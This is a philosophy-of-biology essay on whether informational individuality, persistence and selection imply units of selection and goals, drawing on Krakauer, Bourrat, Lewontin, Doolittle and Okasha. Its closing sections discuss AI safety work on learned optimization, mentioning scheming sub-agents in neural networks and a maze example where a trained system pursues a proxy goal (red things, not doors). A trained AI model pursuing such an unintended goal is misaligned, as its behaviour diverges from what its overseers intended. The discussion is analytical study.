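### From lasting to replicating

Krakauer and colleagues use examples from biology to defend separating individuality from replication. In many ant species most workers never reproduce, and according to Krakauer and colleagues the colony as a whole doesn't replicate either, but its past and future are still continuous. A virus does replicate, but only inside a host cell that supplies most of the proteins it needs.

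To get from individuality to selection, Krakauer and colleagues must therefore also assume that long-lived aggregates could begin to replicate. This is a conjecture about history, and even if it is true, an aggregate could last forever without replicating. They also say they left out the mechanisms that make heredity possible, which an aggregate would have to acquire.

An old theory of the origin of life shows how the conjecture might come true. Lewontin recounts Alexander Oparin's proposal that large molecules in the early oceans gathered into droplets called coacervates. These took in small molecules, grew, and sometimes broke down or divided. Their composition affected how fast they grew and how long they lasted, so some compositions would have replaced others. But this selection depended on droplets dividing and passing on their composition. A droplet that lasted ten times as long without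 dividing would probably have had a higher A*, but would have left no descendants. Lasting longer gives a thing more time to start replicating, but some mountains have lasted hundreds of millions of years without doing so.

### One candidate or a whole population

The individuality scores describe one candidate and its environment, whereas selection is a covariance across a population. Two workshops could each have a hundred sticky switches that differ in how reliably they keep their settings. In the first workshop, nobody makes new switches. In the second, an engineer regularly replaces the least reliable switches with copies of the most reliable. A switch with a given reliability has the same A* and Â in both workshops, but selection occurs only in the second. Selection therefore cannot be detected from any score computed from one switch's settings and immediate surroundings.

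The inference is stronger if each time step is a generation. Krakauer and colleagues allow this, with a parent as the sender of information and its offspring as the receiver. A* computed across many parents and their offspring describes a population. It also covers much of what Lewontin requires, because it is zero if the parents don't vary or if knowing the parents doesn't help to predict the offspring. But A* can be high without the fitness differences that Lewontin also requires. In a dish with no antibiotic, resistant and susceptible bacteria might breed true and divide equally fast. If the two types are equally common, A* is 1 bit, the highest possible value, but there is no selection for resistance.

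A defender could also object that something can be a unit of selection without currently undergoing selection. Clarke defines evolutionary individuality by the capacity to undergo selection at the entity's own level, so the last surviving rhinoceros could still count, although it has no population. This seems reasonable, but the rhinoceros has that capacity because its organs and genes could produce more rhinoceroses, and the sticky switch has no parts that could produce more switches.

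### Tissues, half-organisms and workers

A liver is a good informational individual. Its present state predicts its state an hour later, and the relation is causal, since a surgeon who removes part of the liver changes what it will be like in an hour. But livers don't produce other livers. A child's liver develops from a fertilised egg along with the rest of the child, and the surgeon's change to the parent's liver doesn't affect it. Dawkins drew a related distinction at the level of DNA. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the DNA in a chicken's egg may have an endless line of descendants, while the DNA in its wing is a "dead-end" replicator.

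Lewontin's account contains the best reply. He regards both tissue repair and tumours as natural selection among cells. After an injury, some cells divide faster until the tissue is repaired. In a tumour this control fails, and some cells crowd out the rest. The tumour is a convincing example because its cells pass on mutations that affect how fast they divide. In ordinary repair, cells may divide faster only because of signals from the injury, without any inherited difference. In both cases, though, the cells are the candidates for selection, and the tissue is their population.

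The left half of a dog also carries information about itself into the future, and Â can't exclude it, as Bourrat concedes. A defender could point out that some parts of organisms do reproduce. A willow branch cut off and planted in wet soil may grow into another tree, whereas half a dog dies. A record of the intact tree and the intact dog contains no cuts, so a score computed from it can't show which of the two could reproduce this way.

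Sterile worker ants are a harder case. A worker is a separate animal that moves, feeds and keeps its own internal state, so it should score at least as well as a liver on informational individuality. But Clarke uses sterile workers to show that genetic variation among animals is not enough for selection if the animals can't pass their variants on.

The standard reply appeals to inclusive fitness, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964. It counts an animal's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely they are related. Suppose a worker's foraging allows the queen to raise four extra offspring, whose average relatedness to the worker is one half. The worker then gains 2 units of inclusive fitness without reproducing. If better foragers gain more, genes for good foraging can spread through the queen's other offspring. The worker's success therefore affects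 which genes the colony passes on, which is a good reason to call the worker an interactor.

But the worker qualifies because it has relatives that reproduce, which the individuality score doesn't measure. If the queen dies and the colony can't replace her, the workers may have no reproducing relatives left to help. A worker might still forage for weeks in much the same way, with much the same A*, even though it has almost no chance of adding to its inclusive fitness.

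### Selected parts that depend on a host

The converse claim, that every unit of selection is an informational individual, is more plausible. The usual test case is transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can move or copy themselves to other places in a genome. Retrotransposons, for example, rely on the cell's machinery to make the copies. Variants that leave more copies can become more common even if they damage the host's genes when they insert themselves, so transposable elements meet Lewontin's conditions.

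Selection on such parts can oppose selection on the whole. Lewontin describes variants of a mouse gene that enter a disproportionate share of successful sperm. A mouse with two copies dies or is sterile, depending on the variant, and a small population can go extinct if all its members have two copies of a variant that causes sterility. Selection here acts on chromosomes, mice and populations at once.

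A transposable element can be a good informational individual even though it can't copy itself without its host. The host mainly contributes enzymes and raw materials, while the element contributes the sequence. If an experimenter changes one letter of the element's DNA, later copies have the same change, so the sequence has a high Â. If the observer recorded only whether the element makes a copy in each cell generation, the state of the host might largely determine the result, and the element would score badly. Whether the element counts as an informational individual therefore depends on which variables the observer records, and the same is true of viruses.

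There is also a general argument for the converse, that units of selection must pass on some information. If offspring don't resemble their parents at all, selection in one generation leaves no trace in the next. But units of selection may pass on very little information, so their score can be very close to zero. Suppose each descendant of the bacteria in the dish has only a 60% chance of being the same type as its parent. A parent's type then gives just 0.03 bits of information about a descendant's type, out of a possible 1, but the resistant share still rises from 50% to 55% in one generation.

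### Bourrat's test for a new level

Bourrat combines the score with Lewontin's conditions to study evolutionary transitions in individuality, in which formerly independent units become parts of a larger one. He considers a route called ecological scaffolding, where features of the environment first hold the units together. Suppose bacteria form mats on reed stems in a pond, and bacteria from a single old mat colonise each new stem. The mats vary, and those that send out more colonists have more daughter mats. But the mats satisfy only what Bourrat calls Lewontin-like conditions, because they would fall apart without the reeds. The transition is complete when the mats have evolved their own ways of doing what the reeds did.

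Bourrat proposes two criteria for detecting this. S₁ is an established individual, here a bacterium, and S₂ is the candidate collective, which consists of S₁ and part of its former environment. The first criterion, C1, is

Â(S₂)/H(Ŝ₂) ≥ Â(S₁)/H(Ŝ₁),

with the right-hand side measured before the transition. In other words, the collective must carry forward at least as large a share of its information as the original individual did. Dividing by the entropy prevents the collective from winning merely because it has more possible states. Bourrat suggests also setting a minimum entropy, since a system with very few states can have a high ratio.

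The second criterion, C2, requires Â(S₂) to vary little when an experimenter changes the collective's environment. Suppose a mat is either thick or thin, and keeps its state nine times out of ten while the reeds are there, which gives an Â of 0.53. If it falls apart without them, its Â drops to 0, and the variance across the two environments, weighted equally, is 0.07. If the mat later evolves a way to hold together without the reeds, its Â is 0.53 in both environments and the variance is 0. C2 isn't enough alone, because something with an Â of 0 everywhere also has no variance. C1 would normally exclude such a case.

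C2 captures dependence on a scaffold well, but the experimenter has to limit the range of environments. Boiling water, for example, destroys the organisation of almost every animal, but that doesn't make animals scaffolded collectives.

A bigger problem is that the circles on the dish can pass both criteria. Suppose each bacterium behaves like the memory bit, which ignores its environment and has an Â of 0.53 out of a possible 1. A circle of four unconnected bacteria has an Â of 2.12 out of a possible 4, which is the same ratio, so it passes C1. It also passes C2, since nothing outside the circle affects the bacteria in it. Bourrat tentatively excludes half-organisms by choosing the coarsest description that maximises Â, but this rule would select the whole dish, with or without dividing by entropy, as long as the state of the dish is just a list of the bacteria's states.

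Bourrat could answer that he intends the criteria for collectives that already show Lewontin-like conditions, and that circles on a dish don't produce daughter circles. That is a good answer, and it fits his view that Lewontin's conditions need an account of individuality to complement them. But it means a biologist has to establish reproduction and inheritance separately before the score can help show whether a new unit has formed.

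### Must a unit reproduce on its own?

Human societies are plausible informational individuals, because they can preserve laws, languages and technologies for centuries and their members depend on one another for things that no small group could make. Whether they are also units of selection depends on how much reproduction we require. Nejad Kourki (2025) argues in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* that units of selection must be autonomous reproducers, and that societies generally are not. On this view, reproduction gives a unit its fitness and explains how it accumulates adaptations, so dependence among a society's members is not enough to make the society a unit of selection.

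Nejad Kourki draws on two sceptics. Daniel McShea argues that societies would have to produce many daughter societies for selection to build complex adaptations, and that this rarely happens, since successful societies mostly just grow. Kim Sterelny finds no good candidates for competing groups among foragers. Bands that live together differ too little for selection to have much effect, and the larger groups that share a language don't act as units. Some researchers avoid the problem by attributing fitness to sets of traditions, such as those involved in hunting large game. Nejad Kourki objects that traditions are more like the traits of an individual than like individuals.

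The argument is persuasive about societies, but the general requirement is partly a matter of definition. Nejad Kourki equates units of selection with evolutionary individuals, and acknowledges that a broader usage would include "trait groups", which are sets of organisms that affect one another's fitness. Taken literally, the requirement would also exclude viruses and transposable elements, since neither can reproduce without a host. It seems better to require only that an entity's descendants inherit the ways it differs from others, even if the machinery for reproduction comes from elsewhere. Several philosophers would drop the requirement of reproduction and count differences in survival as selection, in which case many more informational individuals would be subject to it.

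## Can lasting without reproducing count as being selected?

Most beaches consist largely of quartz because other minerals wear out first. When granite weathers, its feldspar and mica turn to clay, while its quartz grains survive and travel down streams to the shore. Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, takes this example from the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who called it natural selection in the nonliving world. No grain has offspring, but quartz makes up a growing share of the grains because it lasts longer.

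If selection for persistence alone is genuine selection, a thing's fitness can be its expected survival. It is then much easier to argue that individuality implies selection, because an informational individual carries information from its past into its future, which seems close to persisting.

### The aspen that grows instead of reproducing

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard regards reproduction as only one of several ways to succeed in evolution. In *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages* (2008), he proposes assessing fitness by how long lineages persist compared with others. A lineage may span thousands of generations or consist of a single organism that stays alive. Clonal plants, colonial organisms and ecosystems led him to this view.

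Bouchard's main example is the quaking aspen. Aspens can grow from seed, but they also send out underground runners that sprout new trunks. The trunks share a root system that carries nutrients between them, so what looks like a forest may be one organism. The largest known aspen, Pando in Utah, has about 47,000 trunks on 43 hectares. It is probably at least 12,000 years old, although a trunk lives for only about 110 years. According to Wasatch Magazine's *Pando's Persistence*, aspens like this one are Bouchard's reason for shifting the focus of evolutionary theory from reproduction to persistence. Counting only seedlings would miss most of what makes such a plant successful, because the shared roots let a grove take over ground faster than its competitors can.

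Bouchard also thinks that selection acts within a grove, because some trunks do better than others. Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, agrees, but objects that this is selection with reproduction, because the trunks produce new trunks. Godfrey-Smith had made the same point about strawberries. If the new plants that grow from a strawberry plant's runners vary, differ in how many runners they send out, and pass on their differences, then the conditions for Darwinian change are met, whether or not we call the process growth.

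This objection holds for the trunks but does not apply to the comparison between whole groves. If some groves outlast others because of their root systems, the surviving groves will have better root systems on average, even if no grove produces another.

### The shrinking population

Suppose there are 1,000 entities that never reproduce. Half are fragile and die at a rate of 10% per step, and the other half are sturdy and die at a rate of 5%. After 20 steps, about 61 of the fragile ones remain (500 × 0.9²⁰) and about 179 of the sturdy ones (500 × 0.95²⁰), so the sturdy type's share has risen from 50% to about 75%. If survival is counted in place of offspring, all of this change falls under the selection term of the Price equation.

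But the population has also shrunk from 1,000 to 240. After 100 steps only about three entities remain, almost certainly all sturdy, and soon there are none.

Godfrey-Smith bases his objection on this shrinkage. In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, he calls selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". Ordinary selection removes less fit organisms and multiplies fitter ones, which gives the next useful mutation many more chances to occur in an organism that already has the last one. This is how selection can help explain the origin of something as complex as an eye. Sorting without multiplication can only explain why some existing types have become more common than others.

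We can illustrate how much multiplication matters with made-up numbers. Suppose an adaptation requires three changes in a fixed order, and an entity has a 1 in 1,000 chance per step of acquiring the next one. In a reproducing population that stays at 1,000, the first change can spread to nearly every member, and the second then turns up about once per step. In the shrinking population, about 15 entities acquire the first change before they die, but they can't pass it on, so each must acquire the second and third changes itself. On average, only 0.004 entities acquire all three.

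The first reply is that survivors can accumulate changes that help them survive longer. If each change halves an entity's death rate, the average rises from 0.004 to about 0.03, which is still tiny. But in a population of a million, about 30 entities would acquire all three changes. Bourrat likewise concludes that complex adaptations are possible in principle without reproduction, given luck or an enormous population.

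In 2014, the biochemist W. Ford Doolittle turned this reply into a general account of selection through survival alone. As Hermida and Okasha describe it in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* (2025), he imagines a population of potentially immortal entities that neither reproduce nor compete. Some happen to acquire changes that make them more likely to survive. The longer the process runs, the more likely the remaining entities are to owe their survival partly to such changes and not just to luck. Hermida and Okasha accept this as genuine natural selection, which is a significant concession because Okasha had written in 2006 that selection on things that do not reproduce is "not very interesting".

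### Parts that multiply inside a whole

An entity that does not reproduce can accumulate changes much more easily if its parts do. *A Chemostat Model for Evolution by Persistence* (Neto and Doolittle, 2022) develops this second reply in a thought experiment. A chemostat is a vessel in which bacteria grow while fresh nutrients flow in and some of the mixture flows out. The imagined chemostat holds a billion cells, all descended from a single *E. coli* cell. The cells always have more food than they need, and the outflow removes them as fast as they multiply.

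Each cell present at some starting time founds a subclone, which consists of that cell and all its descendants. A subclone can grow, shrink or die out, but it can't reproduce, because any new cells belong to it. The outflow removes cells at random, so all but one of the billion subclones will eventually disappear, even if none has an advantage. If a mutation makes the cells of one subclone divide faster, that subclone is more likely to be the last one left.

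As in the calculation, the number of competing subclones can only fall. But the last remaining subclone fills the whole vessel, and its billion cells have been mutating and undergoing selection all along. So the shrinkage that Godfrey-Smith objects to doesn't prevent complex adaptations here.

A critic could say that selection among subclones is just selection among cells. By Hermida and Okasha's test, selection acts on species themselves only if something other than selection among individuals explains why a trait of the species correlates with survival. If grey squirrels drive red squirrels to extinction because each grey squirrel forages better, one species outlasts the other only as a side effect of selection among individual squirrels. A subclone that wins because its cells divide faster also fails the test, because selection among cells explains its success.

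Neto and Doolittle reply that an explanation in terms of subclones is still useful, because many different mutations could have made a subclone grow faster. They compare it to explaining the First World War by Europe's alliances and conflicting interests instead of by the assassin's good aim. This is a reason to keep the explanation, but it doesn't show that there is a second process of selection. They also concede that what happens to the subclones depends on what happens to the cells.

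The example of a mutation that raises the mutation rate is more convincing. Most new mutations are harmful, so cells with the higher rate may reproduce more slowly on average. The subclone they form may still outlast the others, because one of its cells occasionally acquires a mutation that saves the subclone from extinction. The subclone benefits from its genetic variety, which no single cell has.

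Neto and Doolittle use the chemostat as an analogy for clades. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, such as the mammals, so it can't have offspring, though the species within it can multiply. They cite Knope and colleagues, who surveyed about 30,000 living and 20,000 fossil genera of marine animals and found that ecologically varied clades were better protected against extinction, especially mass extinctions. Like the subclone's genetic variety, this ecological variety belongs to the clade and not to any of its members. If this variety does protect clades, the survey is good evidence for persistence selection outside thought experiments.

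### How reproduction could evolve from survival

Bourrat answers the objection differently, by arguing that reproduction can itself evolve in a population that starts without it. He simulates 5,000 "survivors", each with a fixed chance of surviving each step, drawn at random between 0 and 0.99. He then adds abilities in stages. Typical runs went as follows:

| What the model includes | What happened |
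|---|---|
| Survivors only | The population soon died out |
| One member that produces offspring, which can't produce any themselves | The population died out after about 700 steps |
| One member that passes on the ability to reproduce, to at most 20% of its offspring | The population recovered to full size by about step 100, but the best survivors levelled off at 5% of it |
| The same, but offspring also inherit their parent's chance of survival | The best survivors took over within 150 steps |
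| Mutations that change how often and how reliably parents pass on the ability to reproduce | After about 104,000 steps, more than 99.5% of members could reproduce |
| A population of reproducers, with mutations that change how reliably offspring inherit their parent's chance of survival | Inheritance became almost perfect after about 133,000 steps, and survival then rose to the maximum |

The third and fourth rows show that reproduction alone is not enough. If a parent's chance of survival has no effect on its offspring's, good survivors leave offspring that are no better at surviving than anyone else's. The last two rows show that inheritance can evolve by small steps. A parent that more often passes on the ability to reproduce has more grandchildren, even if it lives no longer and has no more children than its neighbours.

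These results support the conjecture by Krakauer and colleagues that things which last long enough could begin to replicate. But Bourrat puts the first reproducer into the population and gives it the most favourable values the model allows, including a 99% chance of surviving each step and ten offspring per step. The models therefore show what could happen once a reproducer appears, but not how likely one is to appear.

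The simulations also support part of Godfrey-Smith's point, because members of the simulated populations already reproduce by the time those populations can build up complex adaptations. Bourrat concludes that selection among survivors and ordinary selection are the same process, and that reproduction is one of its products.

### New members without parents

Papale thinks this still gives reproduction too large a role, because a population could replace its lost members without any of them having offspring. He replaces heredity and reproduction with two properties of whole populations. *Memory* is the correlation between a population's mix of types at one time and its mix at a later time. *Regeneration* is a population's ability to maintain or increase its numbers by any process that produces new members. Papale holds that memory and differences in fitness are enough for minimal selection,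 as in the calculation with 1,000 entities. If the population also regenerates, selection can build complex adaptations.

He illustrates this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Mathieu Charbonneau. A machine synthesises bacteria that can't reproduce and exposes them to a danger such as a toxin. It counts the survivors of each type, then synthesises a new batch in the same proportions. After enough rounds the most resistant type dominates, although none of the bacteria are offspring of earlier ones.

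Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, object that the machine does all the copying. They compare the bacteria to a woman who seems to swim well only because people under the water control her every movement. The comparison is persuasive about what the bacteria could achieve by themselves, but less so about whether selection acts on them. The resistant type spreads because it resists the toxin, as it would if the bacteria copied themselves.

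Papale also gives an example closer to nature. A holobiont is an animal or plant together with the microbes that live in it. In a model by the biologist Joan Roughgarden, holobionts with more beneficial microbes multiply faster. Their young hosts then enter one common pool and their microbes another, and random draws from the two pools make up the next generation. A new holobiont may get its microbes from many earlier ones, so it has no particular parent, but the mix of holobionts still reflects past selection.

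Zhang and Li agree that this is regeneration without lineages, but they deny that such a holobiont is a proper unit of selection, because a mutation that kills the host may not kill its microbes, which can colonise another host. This seems a stronger objection than the one about the swimmer, because it concerns whether the parts of the holobiont share a fate. However, it doesn't apply to some populations that replace their members without parents, such as the synthesised bacteria.

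The two sides disagree less than it may seem. Zhang and Li note that even defenders of the standard view generally accept weak selection among things that don't reproduce. Their dispute with Papale is about whether selection can build complex adaptations without parents and offspring.

A recent model of persistence-driven evolution does without parents and without a machine that keeps count. Adler (2026), in *From episodes to populations*, calls the mechanism stability-driven assembly. Its basic loop is short:

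1. Remove every pattern whose lifetime has run out.
2. Top up the supply of basic elements.
3. Pick two patterns at random and join them.
4. Give the new pattern a lifetime that depends on its stability.

In Adler's example, the elements are A and B. The compound AB lasts 10 generations, ABAB lasts 50, and all other compounds fall apart at once. AB accumulates because it lasts, so two ABs are more likely to meet and form ABAB. ABAB then accumulates even more easily. For instance, if three new ABs formed each generation and nothing used them up, there would be about 30 at any time, whereas one new ABAB per generation would maintain about 50.

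New elements keep arriving, so the population doesn't shrink, and longer-lasting patterns become common even though the program isn't written to favour them. Unequal lifetimes are also realistic. Adler points out that in water without a catalyst, an ester bond breaks within hours, while a peptide bond lasts for years.

It is less clear whether the model has heredity. Adler says it does, in the form of "structural recurrence", meaning that a persistent pattern stays available for the interactions that regenerate it and build larger patterns from it. But in the example with A and B, an existing ABAB doesn't help produce another. New ones form only from pairs of ABs, and would keep forming at the same rate if someone removed every ABAB. So the example shows how lasting parts make more complex wholes likely, which goes beyond sorting quartz from feldspar, but it doesn't show a successful pattern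 passing on what made it successful.

### A population of one

The most ambitious use of persistence selection is in defence of the Gaia hypothesis, which James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis put forward in the 1970s. According to the hypothesis, life as a whole regulates conditions on Earth in ways that keep it habitable. In 1981 Doolittle objected that natural selection would favour such regulation only if the organisms that contributed to it left more offspring than those that didn't, and he saw no reason to think they did. He has since become the main defender of a "Darwinized" Gaia. On this view, the biosphere doesn't need offspring, because something that has survived for billions of years is likely to have accumulated features that help it survive.

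Hermida and Okasha accept this reasoning for a population of biospheres but not for a single one. They argue that selection explains why a population has members of one kind rather than another, and illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. All the children in a class might be good at music because the school admits only children who pass a difficult music exam, or because each child has had years of lessons. The exam explains why the class contains these children instead of others, and the lessons explain why each of them became good at music. Selection works like the exam, whereas a single biosphere that changes over time is like a child who takes lessons.

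They add that nobody could tell selection from luck in a single case. If a coin is slightly biased towards heads and lands heads on its only toss, the result may be due to the bias or to chance. Similarly, a biosphere may have a feature that improves its chances of survival but survive for another reason.

Some defenders of Gaia have therefore looked for a population that Earth's biosphere could belong to. One candidate is all the biospheres in the universe, if Earth's isn't the only one. Hermida and Okasha allow that persistence selection among them could make durable biospheres more common, but this wouldn't explain how Earth's biosphere acquired its durable features.

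Doolittle has also suggested that selection acts on chemical cycles, such as the one in which microbes convert nitrogen from one compound to another and back. Different species can take over a step in the cycle while the cycle itself continues, much as a song can outlast its singers. In *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, Boyle (2025) considers this the most promising approach, but thinks its most basic problem may be defining where one cycle ends and another begins. He proposes counting a recycling pathway and the genes that drive it as a unit only if they have their own effect on the planet's climate or chemistry and this effect influences how long the pathway lasts. Two pathways that recycle the same nutrient could then compete if one caused a lasting change that harmed the other. Boyle thinks this happened after oxygen built up in the atmosphere more than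 two billion years ago, when cycles that were stable in the presence of oxygen displaced others that were not.

This gives persistence selection a real population to act on, but it supports little of the original hypothesis. As Boyle acknowledges, the process preserves conditions that suit the winning pathway, and these may not suit life in general.

### From one entity's score to a population

The case for counting persistence selection as selection is strong if there is a population. It would justify claims such as "this type became more common because its members had a trait that helped them last". These claims require a set of comparable entities and a trait that causes some of them to survive longer, and an individuality score computed from one entity doesn't provide either.

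The first requirement is the problem for Gaia. As with the switches in the two workshops, a sticky switch has the same A* whether it is the only one in the world or one of a thousand that wear out at different rates, but persistence selection could occur only among the thousand.

The second requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because a trait can become more common along with the sturdy type without helping anything survive. If all the sturdy entities in the calculation happened to be red, the share of red ones would also rise from 50% to 75%, but painting a fragile entity red wouldn't help it survive. An experimenter has to change a trait to find out whether it affects survival. Computing Â, Bourrat's causal score, involves a different intervention. Turning a switch on or off shows how its present setting affects its next setting, but not how its stickiness affects its lifespan.

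Something with a high score may even be short-lived. Rust can make a switch stick, which raises its A*, and later make it snap. A quartz grain whose recorded state never changes has an A* of zero but will outlast the feldspar around it. The scores measure how well a thing's state predicts its next state while it exists, whereas persistence selection depends on how long it exists.

A defender of the inference could still measure the scores and lifespans of a whole population of switches, groves or the weights that survive a neural network's training. If higher-scoring members lasted longer, and lowering a member's score shortened its life, this would be good evidence that persistence selection favours informational individuals in that population. But this selection might only have sorted types that were there from the start, as on the beach, unless the members could accumulate changes or something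 replaced the lost ones.

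## Does being selected give a thing goals of its own?

Suppose selection really has acted on a population, and one type is now common because of something its members do. It is natural to say what that activity is for, and then easy to go on to what the members want. This runs together three claims:

1. A thing has a function because of its history of selection.
2. It is useful to describe the thing as if it wanted something.
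3. The thing contains a process that steers towards an outcome.

All three claims are true of a hungry wolf, which is probably why people confuse them. Only the first two are true of a cactus. Its spines have the function of keeping animals from eating it, and a biologist may find it useful to say that the cactus is defending itself. But the cactus would grow the same spines in a greenhouse that no animal ever enters. Only the third claim is about goals in the sense used here, which require behaviour that adapts when circumstances change.

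### Functions come from history

The standard account of the first claim is the selected-effects theory. According to Karen Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), a trait's proper function is the effect that natural selection selected it for. For example, a bird of paradise's courtship dance attracts both mates and predators. Hermida and Okasha point out that the dance evolved because it attracts mates and despite attracting predators, so its function is only to attract mates.

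The theory explains how a thing can have a function that it can't perform. A diseased heart that no longer pumps still has the function of pumping, because earlier hearts helped their owners leave descendants by pumping. The philosopher Justin Garson compares having a function to being a sibling, which also depends entirely on history. He would extend the theory to things that merely outlast others, such as neurons, though he doesn't want it to imply that the hard rocks on a beach have functions.

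Most things with functions have no goals. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, observes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Even when a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two may differ. Freshwater plankton, for example, move up and down each day. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright argued that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them roughly constant, as experiments with artificial lights can show, but that its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but agrees with Wright's general point. If someone shone a bright lamp into a tank with no predators, the plankton would presumably still sink, although sinking would no longer benefit them.

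Ruth Millikan, who developed the selected-effects theory alongside Neander, connects functions to goals. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) holds that people's conscious purposes have proper functions too, and that these coincide with what the people intend. Even if every conscious purpose has a function, it doesn't follow that everything with a function has a purpose in mind. Millikan's own examples of things with proper functions include screwdrivers and kidneys.

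### Unity of purpose

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha addresses the second claim by asking when biologists are right to describe evolved things as agents. Wilson reports in a review of the book that Okasha thinks this language is often justified for the organisms that selection has produced, but often causes confusion when applied to the process of selection.

A biologist might say that worker honeybees eat the eggs of other workers because they want the hive to raise the queen's offspring instead. Okasha doesn't believe that bees want this, because their nervous systems are too simple and their behaviour too rigid. The "goal" in such a sentence is the evolutionary function of the behaviour.

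He nevertheless thinks the language can capture something real, provided the organism has what he calls unity of purpose. This means that its various traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, the organism's fitness. Two of his examples show what happens when unity breaks down:

- In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a variant X chromosome with genes that prevent them from producing any sperm with a Y chromosome. These males make far fewer viable sperm than normal ones. The trait evolved because it benefits the X chromosome, at the fly's expense.
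- An ant with a certain parasite, the lancet liver fluke, climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip. This makes a sheep more likely to eat the ant, which the fluke needs in order to complete its life cycle.

A biologist who treated the fly or the ant as a single agent pursuing its own fitness would not understand either behaviour. Each trait still has a function, but the traits don't all serve one purpose. Okasha describes this as the difference between functions, which belong to parts, and goals, which belong to the whole organism.

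Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees. Humans are often at odds with themselves, and we still call them agents. He also thinks someone determined to treat a disunited organism as an agent can usually find a way. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) make the plant male-sterile, which spreads those genes but doesn't help the plant. Okasha says we can regard sterility as a goal of the genes but not of the plant. Wilson replies that we could just as well say the plant tolerates it.

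Wilson's objection seems right, and it makes unity a poor test of where one agent ends and another begins. But it matters less for whether selection produces goals, because even perfect unity would show only that an organism's traits have compatible functions. All of a plant's traits could contribute to its fitness without any process in the plant aiming at fitness.

### Reading agendas into genes

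Unity is easiest to find in a gene, which in this way of speaking has only one purpose, to outcompete other versions of itself. Wilson thinks this is not enough to make a gene an agent, and he notes that Okasha himself denies that genes behave in goal-directed or flexible ways.

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith goes further and warns against describing evolution as a contest between agents with agendas. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Reply to Peter Godfrey-Smith on selfish memes* (2013), he says that two kinds of story about agents have a special hold on people. In the paternalist kind, a large, benevolent agent intends everything for the best, as in the stronger versions of the Gaia hypothesis. In the paranoid kind, small hidden agents pursue agendas that conflict with our own. His examples include demonic possession, Freud's id and selfish genes. A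 scheming sub-agent in a neural network would fit the paranoid pattern very well. Such sub-agents could still exist, but the appeal of these stories is a reason to be careful before concluding that they do.

Several people have defended talk of agents. In a symposium on Godfrey-Smith's book (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues 2011), the biologist David Queller argued that the metaphor saves a lot of work. Suppose a gene makes an animal behave in a way that gives a full sibling one extra offspring but leaves a half-sibling with three fewer. To work out whether selection will favour the gene, someone can imagine it trying to spread and weight each effect by relatedness, which is a half for full siblings and a quarter for half-siblings. The gain is 0.5 and the loss is 0.75, so selection will not favour it. Building a population-genetic model would take much longer. The biologist Andy Gardner (2019)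 similarly argues, in a reply to Okasha, that logical problems which stump most people become easy when restated in terms of agents with goals.

Godfrey-Smith replied that he was criticizing the idea that evolution itself is a contest between agents, which can give the wrong result. He used a model by Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli, in which some microbes make a chemical that helps their neighbours. Gene A causes a microbe to make it in one way and gene B in another, and a microbe with both genes dies. Suppose carriers of A always interact with carriers of B, while microbes with neither gene interact only with each other. If making the chemical lowers a microbe's fitness by 1 unit and receiving it raises fitness by 3, every producer gains 2 units and non-producers gain nothing, so both genes spread. But carriers of A never help each other, so anyone looking for a selfish gene that benefits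 from the help it causes would expect the helping to die out.

Godfrey-Smith thinks that calling A and B partners adds nothing true to the statement that they meet often and help each other. The example is a good argument against treating hidden agents as the foundation of evolutionary theory, but a weaker one against using them as a shortcut, especially if one checks the answer with a full model when in doubt, as Queller suggests.

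None of this supports the third claim, because Queller grants that genes don't really strategise. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's view is harder to answer, because he rejects any principled distinction between real agents and things we merely describe as agents. Okasha answers that a distinction can have borderline cases and still have clear cases on both sides.

### The bottle cap

AI safety researchers draw a similar distinction between a thing's history and what goes on inside it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) separate what a system is optimized *to do* from what it optimizes *for*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents.

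A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for anything. The optimizer was the person who designed it by searching through possible ways to hold the water in. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, so the fact that a cap reliably holds water doesn't show that it is one. They apply the same reasoning to neural networks that classify images. Training optimizes these networks to make few errors, but the networks generally don't optimize anything themselves. Hubinger and colleagues think the same is true of most organisms. A plant follows rules that evolution selected, whereas a human can also search for a way to get what they want.

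This definition is stricter than the one used here for a goal. A thermostat doesn't search through plans, but it switches the heating on and off to keep a room at a set temperature, which is arguably enough for a very simple goal. Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. The bottle cap has no goal under either definition, because it doesn't search and would do nothing different if the bottle cracked.

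"Risks from Learned Optimization" warns against confusing mesa-optimizers with sub-agents. It uses "mesa-optimizer" for a whole trained network that carries out optimization, not for a smaller agent inside it. So even convincing evidence that training had produced a mesa-optimizer would not be evidence that some subnetwork had goals of its own.

### Why a selected optimizer may aim at something else

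Selection sometimes produces an optimizer, but that optimizer need not aim at its own fitness or at whatever the selection process rewarded. Selection acts on what things do in the circumstances that actually arise, so it can't favour one goal over another if both lead to the same behaviour in all of those circumstances.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a program trained to find its way through mazes. Training rewards it for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. A program that aims at doors and a program that aims at red things do equally well. They behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

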